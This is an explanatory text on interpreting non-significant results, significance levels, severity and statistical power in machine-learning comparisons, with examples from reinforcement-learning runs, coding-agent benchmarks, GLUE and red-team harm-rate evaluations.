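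These figures depend on two strong assumptions. The first is that the true difference may be exactly zero, which is doubtful for two methods that work differently. Karl Pearson made a similar remark in his reply to Buchanan-Wollaston, that he had never found a normal curve to fit anything once there were enough observations. The right-hand column shows the effect of starting from a lower probability of exact equality. The second assumption is that any difference equals the stated amount. If the methods might differ by less, the test has less power to detect that smaller difference, and a non-significant result is weaker evidence against it.

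Another limitation is that the formula uses only whether the result was significant, not the scores. For the Half-Cheetah comparison, Colas and colleagues calculated a 51 percent chance that a one-sided test on five runs would miss a true difference of 1,382 points. Starting from even odds, a non-significant result then gives a probability of about 0.65 that there is no difference. But the observed gap was 1,382 points, which is about five times as likely if the true difference is 1,382 as if it is zero. Taking the gap into account lowers the probability of no difference to about 0.17.

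The observed gap is the alternative most favourable to a difference, so 0.17 is a low estimate of the probability that the methods are equal. If the alternative is the counternull, 2,764, the two explanations predict the scores equally well and the probability stays at 0.50. Ratios of this kind are Bayes factors, which researchers can also use to look for positive evidence of equality. A non-significant result alone does not determine the probability that the methods are equal.

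### Which upper limits the result supports

A non-significant result can rule out some differences. Mayo and Spanos propose a way to identify which ones without assigning a probability to any hypothesis. They say a claim passes a *severe test* if it agrees with the data and the test would very probably have produced a less favourable result if the claim were false.

After a failure to reject, the useful claims are upper limits, such as "parameter noise is better by less than 2,785 points". The severity of this claim is the probability of observing a gap larger than 1,382 if the true difference were 2,785. In general, for an upper limit L:

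severity = P(observed gap > 1,382, if the true difference is L)

A difference of 2,785 is 1.88 standard errors above the observed gap, which gives a severity of 0.95 on the t-distribution with 7.4 degrees of freedom. Other limits give the following values.

| Claim about parameter noise's true advantage | Severity |
|---|---|
| It is zero or less | 0.05 |
| It is below 500 | 0.14 |
| It is below 1,000 | 0.31 |
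| It is below 1,382 | 0.50 |
| It is below 2,000 | 0.78 |
| It is below 2,785 | 0.95 |
| It is below 3,500 | 0.99 |

If the advantage were 2,785 points or more, an experiment like this would have produced a larger gap than the one observed at least 95 percent of the time, so the claim that the advantage is below 2,785 is well tested. The claim that it is below 1,382 is not well tested, because even if the advantage were exactly 1,382, half of such experiments would give a gap no larger than the one observed. The worst-tested claim in the table is that parameter noise has no advantage, which is the conclusion people usually want to draw from a non-significant result. The later comparison with ten runs of each variant gave a gap of 1,633, which is below 2,785 but not below 1,382.

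The limit of 2,785 is also the upper end of a 90 percent confidence interval, so a reader with the interval does not need a new statistic. Severity adds a grade for each possible claim.

Mayo and Spanos illustrate the usual mistake with a character named Ms Rosy, who tests whether an average exceeds 12. The standard error is 0.2, and she rejects the null hypothesis if the observed average is above 12.4. She observes 12.3, fails to reject, and infers that the true average exceeds 12 by at most 0.1. The severity of that claim is only 0.16, because if the true average were 12.1, she would observe an average above 12.3 only 16 percent of the time. The same data strongly support the claim that the true average is at most 13, which has a severity of 0.9997.

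The example also shows that severity takes account of the scores the researchers obtained, whereas power, which Neyman used, depends only on the plan of the test. The power of Ms Rosy's test to detect an excess of 0.2 is about 0.17, so judged by power alone, every non-significant result is equally poor evidence that the excess is below 0.2. But an observed average of 12.39 almost reaches the threshold, while one of 11.8 falls well short of it. Mayo and Spanos calculate a severity of 0.17 for the claim in the first case and 0.977 in the second.

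*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* argues that if researchers accept every claim whose severity exceeds a fixed threshold, their conclusions need not converge on the truth as samples grow, so the threshold has to rise with the sample size. An upper limit set at a severity of 0.95 will fall below the true difference in about 5 percent of experiments, however many runs each one includes. This matters less for a comparison of five runs, where the range of well-tested claims is wide anyway.

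### "Equally effective", "on par" and "within noise"

A well-known warning against reading non-significance as equality comes from medicine. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between treatments. The word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to provide evidence of one. They cite a review of 71 trials from 1978 and 1979 with p-values above 0.1, of which only 30 percent were large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting even a 50 percent difference in effectiveness.

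One of their examples is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding veins. By its own calculation the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it enrolled 100. It therefore had a 5 percent chance of a significant result if the clinically worthwhile difference existed (the first row of the probability table above). The investigators nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95 percent confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

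The harm from this mistake is clearer in their other example. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks, only five found a significant effect. Together, the trials showed a 22 percent reduction in deaths, and Altman and Bland write that the lack of significance in most of them long delayed recognition of streptokinase's value.

They say it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it. A research team can likewise keep its old training method after a non-significant comparison, but it would be wrong to claim that the comparison showed the new method to be no better.

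In machine-learning papers, the same claim often appears as "on par" or "no drop in accuracy". The second phrase is common when a team has made a model smaller or faster. Suppose model B in the invented comparison is a compressed copy of model A. It scored 3 points lower, with a p-value of 0.29. "No significant drop" would be accurate, but "no drop" would be wrong because the observed score fell. The 95 percent interval includes a loss of almost 10 points, and the smallest upper limit on the loss with a severity of 0.95 is about 8 points.

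"Within noise" is more ambiguous. If "noise" means the standard deviation between runs, a gap within it can still be highly significant, as was the gain that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured from a larger language model. If "noise" means the largest gap that would not be significant, that limit depends on the number of runs. With the Half-Cheetah spreads, it is more than three times as large for three runs of each variant as for twenty. A team that wants to report no difference can therefore make that result more likely by running fewer seeds.

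## What does the significance level decide?

The significance level sets how large a gap must be, given the number of runs and their spread, before researchers reject the null hypothesis. They choose it before the experiment, based on how many false alarms they can tolerate. A lab that compares 200 pairs of equally good methods a year will report about 10 differences that do not exist if it uses a level of 0.05, and about 2 if it uses 0.01. Like any rule of the kind Neyman and Pearson proposed, the significance level does not identify which results are mistakes.

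The usual significance level of 0.05 is only a convention, as Williams points out, and a lab may have good reasons to choose another. It might accept 0.10 for a change to its training code that it can undo the next day, but require 0.01 before it retrains a large model. Either way, it has to choose the level before it runs the experiment. Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, defines alpha as an error rate that researchers fix in advance, and adds that the p-value, which comes from the data, is not an error rate. A researcher who plans to use 0.05, gets a p-value of 0.08 and then raises the level to 0.10 has a false-alarm rate of at least 10 percent, and a higher one if they would also have raised the level for a p-value of 0.12.

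### The Half-Cheetah scores under five rules

The table applies five rules to the ten Half-Cheetah runs, which gave an observed gap of 1,382 points. The last column gives the approximate chance that each rule would miss a true difference of 1,382 points.

| Rule | False alarms if the variants are equal | Smallest significant gap | Verdict on the 1,382-point gap | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
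| One-sided, 0.10 | 10% | 1,050 | Reject | One in three |
| One-sided, 0.05 | 5% | 1,400 | Do not reject | One in two |
| Two-sided, 0.10 | 10% | 1,400 | Do not reject | One in two |
| Two-sided, 0.05 | 5% | 1,750 | Do not reject | Two in three |
| Two-sided, 0.01 | 1% | 2,570 | Do not reject | Nine in ten |

Only the first rule leads to rejection, although the evidence is the same in every row. The one-sided test at 0.05 narrowly misses rejection, with a p-value of about 0.052. If every run with parameter noise had scored 25 points higher, that test would have rejected the null hypothesis. Scores of the same variant typically differed from their average by about 1,000 points, so 25 points should hardly change anyone's view of the two variants.

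The table also shows that moving a two-sided test from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts false alarms from five in 100 to one, but the test then misses a true difference of 1,382 points about nine times in ten. Colas and colleagues explain that both effects come from raising the same threshold, and that more runs can reduce misses without adding false alarms. If a team adopts a strict level without adding runs, its non-significant results become less informative, even though the team may look more rigorous.

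### One-sided and two-sided tests

A one-sided test at 0.05 and a two-sided test at 0.10 require the same gap of 1,400 points in favour of parameter noise, because the two-sided test divides its alpha between the two directions and the one-sided test uses all of it for one.

*deep-significance* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2022), a software package of statistical tests for machine learning, uses the one-sided null hypothesis. A test of that hypothesis cannot show that the new method is worse. If parameter noise had scored 3,000 points lower than action noise, with the same standard error, the one-sided p-value would have been about 0.998, which is non-significant. A two-sided test would have given about 0.005. After a non-significant one-sided test, the new method's average score could be anywhere from slightly higher to far lower, so a reader has to check the averages.

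Researchers also have to choose the direction of a one-sided test before they see the scores. Colas and colleagues allow such a test when there is a prior reason to expect one algorithm to be better. If researchers instead look at the averages first and then test whichever variant is ahead, they will reject whenever either variant leads by 1,400 points, so their real false-alarm rate is 10 percent rather than the 5 percent they report.

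The threshold for significance also depends on whether the reported p-value covers one tail or both. The tutorial tells readers to compare p with alpha in a one-sided test and with half of alpha in a two-sided test, which is correct if p is the area in one tail. But the p-value of 0.1 that the tutorial gives for the Half-Cheetah comparison is the area in both tails, so the correct threshold is alpha itself. Comparing it with half of alpha would turn a 0.05 test into a 0.025 test.

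### What alpha does not measure

A significance level of 0.05 means that about 5 percent of comparisons between equal methods will give a significant result, which is a false alarm. The share of significant results that are false alarms also depends on the power and on how many pairs really differ, so it need not be 5 percent. In the hypothetical set of 2,000 comparisons, half of them between equal methods, about 50 of the 1,000 equal pairs will give a significant result. If the power is 0.8, there are also 800 correct detections, and false alarms make up 6 percent of the significant results. If the power is 0.2, there are 200 correct detections, and the share of false alarms is 20 percent. If only 200 of the 2,000 pairs really differ and the power is 0.2, the same level gives 90 false alarms and 40 correct detections, so more than two thirds of the significant results are wrong.

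Alpha also does not measure the size of a gap, because the gap needed for significance depends on the number of runs. Williams reproduces a principle from the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values that neither a p-value nor statistical significance measures the size or importance of an effect. With enough data, a test can reject the null hypothesis even when the difference is too small to matter.

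Results that just pass the same significance threshold can provide different amounts of evidence, depending on the experiment. Suppose that two methods are either equal or differ by five standard errors, which the experiment would almost certainly detect. If the methods are equal, 1 percent of experiments produce a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05. If they differ, only about 0.04 percent do, because most p-values would be far smaller. A p-value in this range is therefore more than 20 times as likely if the methods are equal, yet a test at the 0.05 level rejects equality. Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. It disappears if the true difference might also be as small as two standard errors, because a p-value of 0.045 is typical for a difference of that size. The example therefore does not show that p-values near 0.05 generally favour equality.

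### When the real false-alarm rate is higher than the stated one

Alpha equals the false-alarm rate only if the test's assumptions hold. Colas and colleagues begin their tutorial by comparing two sets of five runs on Half-Cheetah, both from the same standard implementation of DDPG. The confidence intervals around the two learning curves barely overlap. Welch's t-test gives a p-value of 0.031, and the bootstrap gives a 95 percent interval for the difference of 259 to 1,564 points, so both tests falsely find a significant difference.

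A test at the 0.05 level is supposed to make this mistake one time in 20, so a single case does not show that the test is faulty. To measure the real rate, the researchers took 42 runs of DDPG with action noise, drew two separate groups at random, and tested them against each other as if they came from different algorithms. They repeated this many times with groups of 2 to 21 runs. Since all the runs came from one algorithm, every rejection was a false alarm. With five runs in each group, the bootstrap rejected the null hypothesis about 10 percent of the time, twice the stated rate. Welch's test rejected it slightly more than 5 percent of the time.

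The excess for Welch's test is weak evidence of a problem. If the researchers used 1,000 repetitions, as their procedure suggests, a measured rate near 5 percent has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The excess for the bootstrap is far larger than that and results from how the method works.

The bootstrap draws five scores at random, with replacement, from each variant's five and takes the difference between the two averages. It repeats this at least 1,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the differences is the confidence interval. With few runs, this interval is too narrow for two reasons. First, the resampled averages scatter around the sample's own average and not the true one, so with five runs they vary about 11 percent less than the usual standard error. Second, the method ignores the uncertainty in estimating the spread from five runs, so the interval extends only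 about 1.96 standard errors each way, compared with 2.34 for Welch's test. By calculation, a bootstrap test on normally distributed scores with equal spreads would raise a false alarm about 12 percent of the time with five runs per method and 6 percent with twenty. This agrees with the tutorial's advice not to use the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

The same weakness explains why the two tests disagreed on the five-run Half-Cheetah data. Welch's interval includes zero, but the bootstrap interval in the tutorial runs from 795 to 2,692 and excludes it. (The lower end looks too high. Resampling runs with these standard deviations should put it near 80, still above zero.) A paper that had used only the bootstrap would have reported a significant difference. It might well have been right, since the later comparison with ten runs of each variant points to a real difference. But a test that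 rejects more often raises more false alarms as well as catching more real differences, and the stated level of 0.05 does not reflect this.

Ulmer and colleagues got more reassuring results when they repeatedly drew two samples from one distribution and counted how often each test declared a difference. They used four shapes of distribution, including one with two peaks. The t-test, the bootstrap and several others declared a difference around 5 percent of the time. Their bootstrap returns a p-value, whereas the tutorial checks whether an interval contains zero, which may explain part of the disagreement. The test they recommend for unusual distributions measures how far one method's scores exceed the other's across the whole range, not only on average. Its false-alarm rate fell below that of the other tests as the samples grew, but it also missed more real differences.

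A team with a few dozen runs of its own baseline can estimate the test's false-alarm rate on its benchmark by repeating the tutorial's experiment: repeatedly split the runs into two groups, test one against the other, and count the rejections. Testing many methods or benchmarks at once raises the chance of a false alarm further, unless the team corrects for it.

### A significant result next to a non-significant one

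If one gain is significant and another is not, that alone doesn't show that the first is larger, though papers often conclude that it is. Suppose a new training method raises accuracy by 2.5 points on a coding benchmark and by 1.0 point on a mathematics benchmark, each with a standard error of 1.0. With enough runs to use the normal curve, the p-values are about 0.01 and 0.32. These p-values don't show that the method helps with coding but not with mathematics.

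That sentence compares the two gains, but neither test did. The gains differ by 1.5 points, and because both are uncertain, the standard error of the difference is √(1.0² + 1.0²), or about 1.41. The difference is 1.06 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.29. Even if the gain in mathematics had been zero, the difference would have been 2.5 points, or 1.77 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.08.

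Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, point out that even large changes in the p-value can be due to chance, not just small ones like 0.049 to 0.051. A post on Gelman's blog, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), gives the example of p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most researchers would read as "nothing there" and "very strong evidence". The corresponding estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, they are about 1.1 standard errors of their difference apart, so chance could easily have produced both.

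The mistake is easy to make with an ablation table, which reports a system's score as researchers add or remove one component at a time. Suppose that component A adds 2.5 points to the baseline, with an asterisk for significance, and component B adds 1.0 point without one. Concluding that A matters and B does not would be the same mistake. The right test compares the system with A directly to the system with B. Both gains are measured against the same baseline, so its noise cancels out of this comparison. If all three systems are equally noisy and their runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.0 instead of 1.41, and the p-value is about 0.13. The table supports including A, but it does not show that A adds more than B or that B adds nothing.

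The two Half-Cheetah experiments also differed in significance. The gap was 1,382 points and non-significant with five runs, and 1,633 points and significant with ten. These gaps differ by 251 points, with a standard error of about 940 if the ten runs were all new, so the experiments agree closely.

### How often a verdict repeats

Berrar calculates how often a significant result would be significant again, in the same direction, if someone repeated the experiment exactly but with new data. For a p-value just under 0.05, the chance is about 50 percent. If the true difference equals an observed gap that only just passed the threshold, about half of all repeats will not be significant. The chance is about 75 percent for a p-value of 0.01 and 95 percent for a p-value of about 0.003. Berrar cites an older survey in which 60 percent of 70 academic psychologists thought that a p-value of 0.01 meant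 a 99 percent chance of getting a significant result again.

In one of his examples, classifier A beats classifier B on 29 of 44 datasets, which gives a p-value of 0.0488. If A's true rate of winning is 29 in 44, a repeat of the comparison has a 57 percent chance of being significant. But 44 datasets are too few to estimate that rate precisely, and the plausible chances range from 2.5 to 99 percent. Non-significant results are also uncertain. If A wins on 24 datasets, the p-value is 0.65, yet the chance that a repeat would show A to be significantly better could be as high as about 76 percent.

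Berrar also checked the theory on simulated data, where he could repeat an experiment 1,000 times. In one study he compared two copies of the same classifier and gave one copy the correct answers to a few randomly chosen cases, so he knew that the difference was real. When that copy received 3 percent of the answers, the average result had a p-value of 0.034, but only 496 of the 1,000 repeats were significant. When it received 2 percent, the average result had a p-value of 0.085, and only 200 repeats were significant, so the other 800 failed to detect a real difference.

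These replication rates hold if the first experiment was typical. In practice, researchers tend to notice and publish significant results, which overstate the true difference on average, so results with p-values just under 0.05 probably replicate less than half the time.

Berrar recommends that papers claiming new discoveries aim for p-values of around 0.003. Other researchers have proposed a threshold of 0.005 for such claims, and particle physicists commonly require about 0.0000003. For the five-run Half-Cheetah comparison, a two-sided level of 0.003 would raise the smallest significant gap to about 3,200 points, more than twice the observed gap. A lower threshold makes the results that pass more trustworthy, but very few real differences would pass without more runs.

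### Should there be a threshold at all?

Some statisticians think lowering the threshold would not help, because the problem is sorting results into two groups. In *Scientists rise up against statistical significance*, a comment in *Nature* with more than 800 signatories, Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (2019) argue that researchers should stop using p-values to decide whether a result supports or refutes a scientific hypothesis. They do not want to ban p-values, and they accept thresholds for some specialised decisions, such as whether a manufacturing process meets a quality standard. In an editorial in *The American Statistician* the same month, Wasserstein (2019) went further than the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement and advised researchers to stop using the words "statistically significant".

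Amrhein and his co-authors argue that yes-or-no decisions should rest on the costs, benefits and likelihoods of the possible outcomes. This is their reply to the objection they hear most often, that people need a threshold to make such decisions. For a lab choosing between two training methods, this is sensible advice. If the methods cost the same, the lab loses nothing by picking the one with the higher average, whatever the p-value. If the new one costs twice as much to run, a p-value of 0.04 does not show that the gain is worth the money.

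There is less agreement on what researchers should report instead. Amrhein and his co-authors want exact p-values, such as 0.021 or 0.13. Gelman supports their campaign but, in *abandon retire statistical significance your chance to sign a petition* (2019), calls a figure like 0.021 "ridiculous over-precision" and prefers the estimate and its standard error.

On the other side, Mayo, who developed severe testing with Spanos, defends thresholds that researchers set in advance. She argues that a claim has not faced a real test unless some results would have counted against it. If researchers can weigh each p-value as they please after seeing it, no result has to count as a failure. Berrar summarises Lakens and others as considering the p-value meaningful if researchers use it properly. *Gelman's Type-S Error*, a post on a blog about replication, defends tests as a way to infer the direction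 of an effect and complains that critics attack a ritual which psychologists were already debating in the 1990s. The dispute has continued, partly on Mayo's blog, where Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, repeated that screening results by significance causes many problems but that p-values are not useless.

The two sides are closer on non-significant results than on significant ones. Mayo and Spanos reject the step from "not significant" to "no difference" as firmly as Amrhein and his co-authors do, and both sides would want to know which differences the data don't rule out. They disagree about whether a result that misses a preset threshold should stop researchers from claiming an improvement. Mayo's argument implies that it should in the Half-Cheetah comparison with five runs, since the researchers had set the significance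 level at 0.05. Her opponents would report the gap with its confidence interval, without classifying it as significant or non-significant.

Machine-learning researchers have had the same argument. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2017), in *Time for a Change*, urged the field to abandon significance tests for Bayesian analysis. In 2019, Berrar and Dubitzky also asked whether the field should abandon the tests. By 2024, Berrar considered this unrealistic because the tests were so widely used, and asked journals and conferences to put more weight on replication.

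Statistical tests may be common in comparisons of classifiers, but they are rare in papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 such papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so at most 16 percent ran a test. The choice of alpha makes no difference in the other 84 percent, because they compared results without considering whether one model's lead could be due to chance. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that researchers avoid tests because they seem complicated and few people reward their use.

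## How likely was the experiment to miss a real difference?

Alpha limits the rate of false positives, but not how often a test misses a real difference. The chance of a miss depends on the size of the difference, the run-to-run variance and the number of runs. Researchers can calculate this chance before running the experiment, or work out how many runs they need to reduce it to an acceptable level. Readers can use the same calculation to check whether an experiment with a non-significant result had much chance of detecting a real difference.

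### The planning formula

Suppose the true difference between two methods is Δ, each method's scores have a standard deviation of σ between runs, and researchers run each method n times. The standard error of the gap between the methods' average scores is then σ√(2/n). If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, the observed gaps would form a bell curve centered on Δ, with a standard deviation equal to that standard error.

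A two-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects the null hypothesis when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If Δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of the observed gaps would fall short and the power would be 50 percent. For a power of 80 percent, Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80 percent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So the researchers need

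Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

n = 2σ² (z_α + z_power)² / Δ²

The variance σ² measures how noisy the runs are, and the 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. z_α is the number of standard errors the observed difference must reach to be significant, which is 1.96 for a two-sided level of 0.05 and 2.58 for 0.01. z_power is the extra margin that keeps misses rare, which is 0.84 for 80 percent power and 1.64 for 95 percent. Δ is the difference the researchers want to be able to detect, and they have to choose it.

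At a significance level of 0.05 and 80 percent power, the formula simplifies to about 16σ²/Δ² runs per model. In the invented comparison of models A and B, the standard deviation was 3 points, so detecting a true difference of 3 points would take about 16 runs of each model, but the researchers made only three.

Because Δ is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of runs required. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points between A and B would take 63 runs of each, and detecting a difference of 0.75 points would take 252. Halving the standard deviation cuts the number of runs to a quarter.

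### Sixty thousand attempts by coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the variance that the formula needs for coding agents. They paired each of three language models with two scaffolds, which are programs that give a model its tools and return the results to it. They tested each pairing at a temperature of zero and at the model's recommended temperature, for 12 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all.

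The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. At a temperature of zero, none of the six pairings had a lower standard deviation than at the recommended temperature, and three had standard deviations above 1.5 points.

Small differences early in an attempt explain much of this. In one example at temperature zero, two runs wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a task before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They then looked for the faulty code in different ways, and only the second run solved the task.

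Using the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the researchers calculated how many runs of each agent a comparison needs. The formula reproduces their two main results:

- For a 2-point improvement, 2 × 1.5² × 2.80² / 2² = 8.8, or 9 runs.
- For a 1-point improvement, 2 × 1.5² × 2.80² / 1² = 35.3, or 36 runs.

Their full table for a level of 0.05 and 80 percent power shows how much the answer depends on the spread:

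| Improvement to detect | Runs per agent, SD 0.7 | SD 1.5 | SD 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of runs needed to detect an improvement grows with the inverse square of its size. The paper's captions incorrectly call this growth exponential. Detecting a one-point difference between two agents takes 36 runs of each on 500 tasks, or 36,000 attempts, more than half as many as in the whole study.

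The small run counts in the table are too low, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known, while a t-test has to estimate it from the runs. With two runs of each agent and a standard deviation of 1.5, a t-test would detect a 5-point difference only about 45 percent of the time, not 80 percent. The error shrinks as the number of runs increases. For the 2-point improvement, a t-test needs 10 runs where the formula gives 9.

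Most papers report these scores from a single run of each agent. With one run each, even a researcher who knew the standard deviation would detect a true 2-point improvement only about 16 percent of the time. The improvement would have to be about 6 points to be detected 80 percent of the time.

Ten runs of each agent can make a non-significant result informative. The model Devstral-2 scored 63.5 percent on average at its recommended temperature and 63.8 percent at zero, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.6 points. The difference is not significant, and the test had about an 86 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. The 95 percent interval for the change in score at temperature zero is about −1.0 to 1.6 points, so a 2-point effect of temperature on this agent is unlikely. The test could easily have missed a true difference of half a point.

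The formula also assumes that scores have a bell-shaped distribution. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this assumption for each of the 12 configurations and could reject it for only one. They add that such a test has little power with ten runs, so the other 11 results do not confirm the assumption.

### Too few test questions

The number of questions in a benchmark limits power, just as the number of runs does. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimated the smallest gain over the best existing model that a researcher could detect with 80 percent power on each task in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. It then compared this with the average gain in papers that claimed a record.

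| GLUE task | Test questions | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed gain was well below what the test set could reliably detect. Only 46 percent of all the reported improvements had adequate predicted power. In machine translation, a typical test set of 2,000 sentences gave about 75 percent power to detect a difference of one point in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones.

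GLUE has long been too easy for current models, but new benchmarks have the same limitation. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, reports its own smallest detectable difference. Its main test has 322 questions. On average, any two of the top five systems disagree on 3.6 percent of them, with one right and the other wrong. At a significance level of 0.01, the smallest difference that a test could detect with 80 percent power is about 3.6 points, which is larger than the largest gap among the five systems, 2.8 points.

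The gap between two systems cannot exceed the share of questions on which they disagree, so a system could lead by 3.6 points only if it were right on every disputed question. For a single language, with about 26 questions, the same approximation gives a limit of 34 points for two systems that disagree on a quarter of the questions. Their gap can be at most 25 points, so the experiment could not reliably detect any true difference between them. *PolyRoute* therefore does not rank systems by language.

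### "No significant difference in harm"

Power is lowest when researchers count a rare event. In a red-team evaluation, they send a model prompts designed to provoke harmful responses and count how many succeed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how likely each of eight test suites was to detect a drop in harm rate from 1 percent in an old model to 0.5 percent in a new one.

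The planning formula applies here with one change. The variance of a single yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), so the sum of the two models' variances replaces 2σ²:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 3,679

Kaur gives this as the number of prompts per model needed for 80 percent power with a one-sided test at 0.05. A two-sided test needs about 4,670. The largest of the eight suites has 2,100 prompts.

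The table shows four of them. The last column gives the probability of no difference after a non-significant result, calculated with the earlier formula. It assumes that "no difference" and "harm has halved" were the only possibilities and were equally plausible before the test.

| Suite | Prompts | Expected harmful responses, old and new model | Power | Probability of no difference after a non-significant result |
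|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 2.5 and 1.25 | 14.9% | 53% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 4 and 2 | 18.7% | 54% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 5.2 and 2.6 | 22.6% | 55% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 21 and 10.5 | 59.3% | 70% |

A test with 520 prompts would usually fail to detect a halving of the harm rate. For someone who thought it 50 percent likely that there was no real difference, a result of "no significant difference in harm" would raise that probability only to 55 percent.

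The more dangerous mistake is to conclude that harm has not increased when it has. Suppose a developer reports that a new, more capable model shows no significant increase in harm over its predecessor. If the true rate of harm had doubled from 1 to 2 percent, a two-sided test with 520 prompts per model would miss the increase about three times in four.

Kaur assumed these harm rates rather than measuring them. The suites also measure different things: XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The figures therefore describe what a suite of a given size could detect, not how good each suite is. If the harm rate is 8 percent, four of the eight suites have enough power to detect a halving of that rate. The calculation also treats prompts as independent, but many suites contain families of similar prompts. If prompts come in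 families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 270 independent ones.

It takes far fewer prompts to show that one model's harm rate is low than to show that two models' rates differ. If a model gives no harmful response to 520 prompts, its harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57 percent with 95 percent confidence. When neither model gives a harmful response, a developer can report that upper limit for each, which is more useful than reporting that their rates do not differ significantly.

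### The Half-Cheetah comparison: 51 percent or 68 percent?

Colas and colleagues calculated the chance that their test on five runs of each variant had missed a real difference. They took the true difference to be 1,382 points, the gap they had observed, and used the t-distribution instead of the normal curve:

chance of a miss = P(T < t_α − Δ / standard error)

Here T follows the t-distribution and t_α is the number of standard errors the test requires. They report a miss probability of 0.51 with five runs of each variant and 0.19 with ten. Because 0.19 was below their limit of 0.2, they chose ten runs for the next experiment.

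Both figures belong to a one-sided test, which the formula describes. A two-sided test misses more often:

| Runs of each variant | Δ / standard error | One-sided threshold | Chance of a miss | Two-sided threshold | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.85 | 1.88 | 0.51 | 2.34 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 2.62 | 1.74 | 0.19 | 2.11 | 0.31 |

The tutorial's p-value of 0.1 is two-sided, so the matching probability of missing a real difference is 0.68. To keep that probability below 0.2 with a two-sided test, the researchers would have needed about 13 runs of each variant.

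### Why power at the observed gap adds nothing

The power figures of 0.51 and 0.68 share a more serious problem, which is that both assume the true difference equals the gap the experiment measured. Statisticians call power calculated this way *observed power*. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) showed in *The Abuse of Power* that it depends only on the p-value and the significance level, so it adds no information to them. They also found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended calculating power after the experiment to help interpret non-significant results, and some statistical software prints observed power automatically.

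The reason is visible in the formula. Observed power depends on how far the observed gap lies from the threshold, measured in standard errors, and the p-value already measures the same distance. For a two-sided test at 0.05 with a known spread, each p-value has its own observed power:

| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 |
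| 0.50 | 0.10 |

The tutorial's 0.51 is a number of this kind. The one-sided p-value for the five-run comparison is about 0.052, just above the threshold, so the observed power is just below one half and the chance of a miss is just above it. Anyone who knew the p-value could have predicted this without looking at the rewards. For the two-sided test, the p-value of 0.10 corresponds to an observed power of 0.32. This is slightly below the 0.38 in the table because five runs give an uncertain estimate of the spread.

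Low observed power is not evidence that a test missed a real difference, though researchers often use it to explain away a non-significant result. In tests like these, observed power is around one half or lower after every non-significant result, however many runs the experiment had. For example, if two methods are truly equal and researchers run each one a thousand times, a p-value of 0.5 still gives an observed power of 0.10.

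Hoenig and Heisey also describe a contradiction that follows from treating high observed power as support for the null hypothesis. Suppose two experiments give non-significant results, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.60. The first has higher observed power, so by this reasoning it is stronger evidence for the null hypothesis. But its p-value is lower, which makes it stronger evidence against the null hypothesis.

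*ZAPS-DA* (2026) is a recent example of calculating power from the observed result. It compares two versions of a control algorithm on 150 pairs of episodes and finds that one earns 17.8 points less reward, with a p-value of 0.040. It reports an "achieved power" of about 0.54, which is the figure in the table for that p-value. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) accepts that observed power is often uninformative for a single test, but defends calculating power from observed effect sizes and objects to the way others cite the 2001 article.

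The name "observed power" can also mislead. Kaur's reporting template for red-team evaluations has a row with that name, but the row is for the power to detect a difference that the evaluators specified in advance, which is the legitimate calculation.

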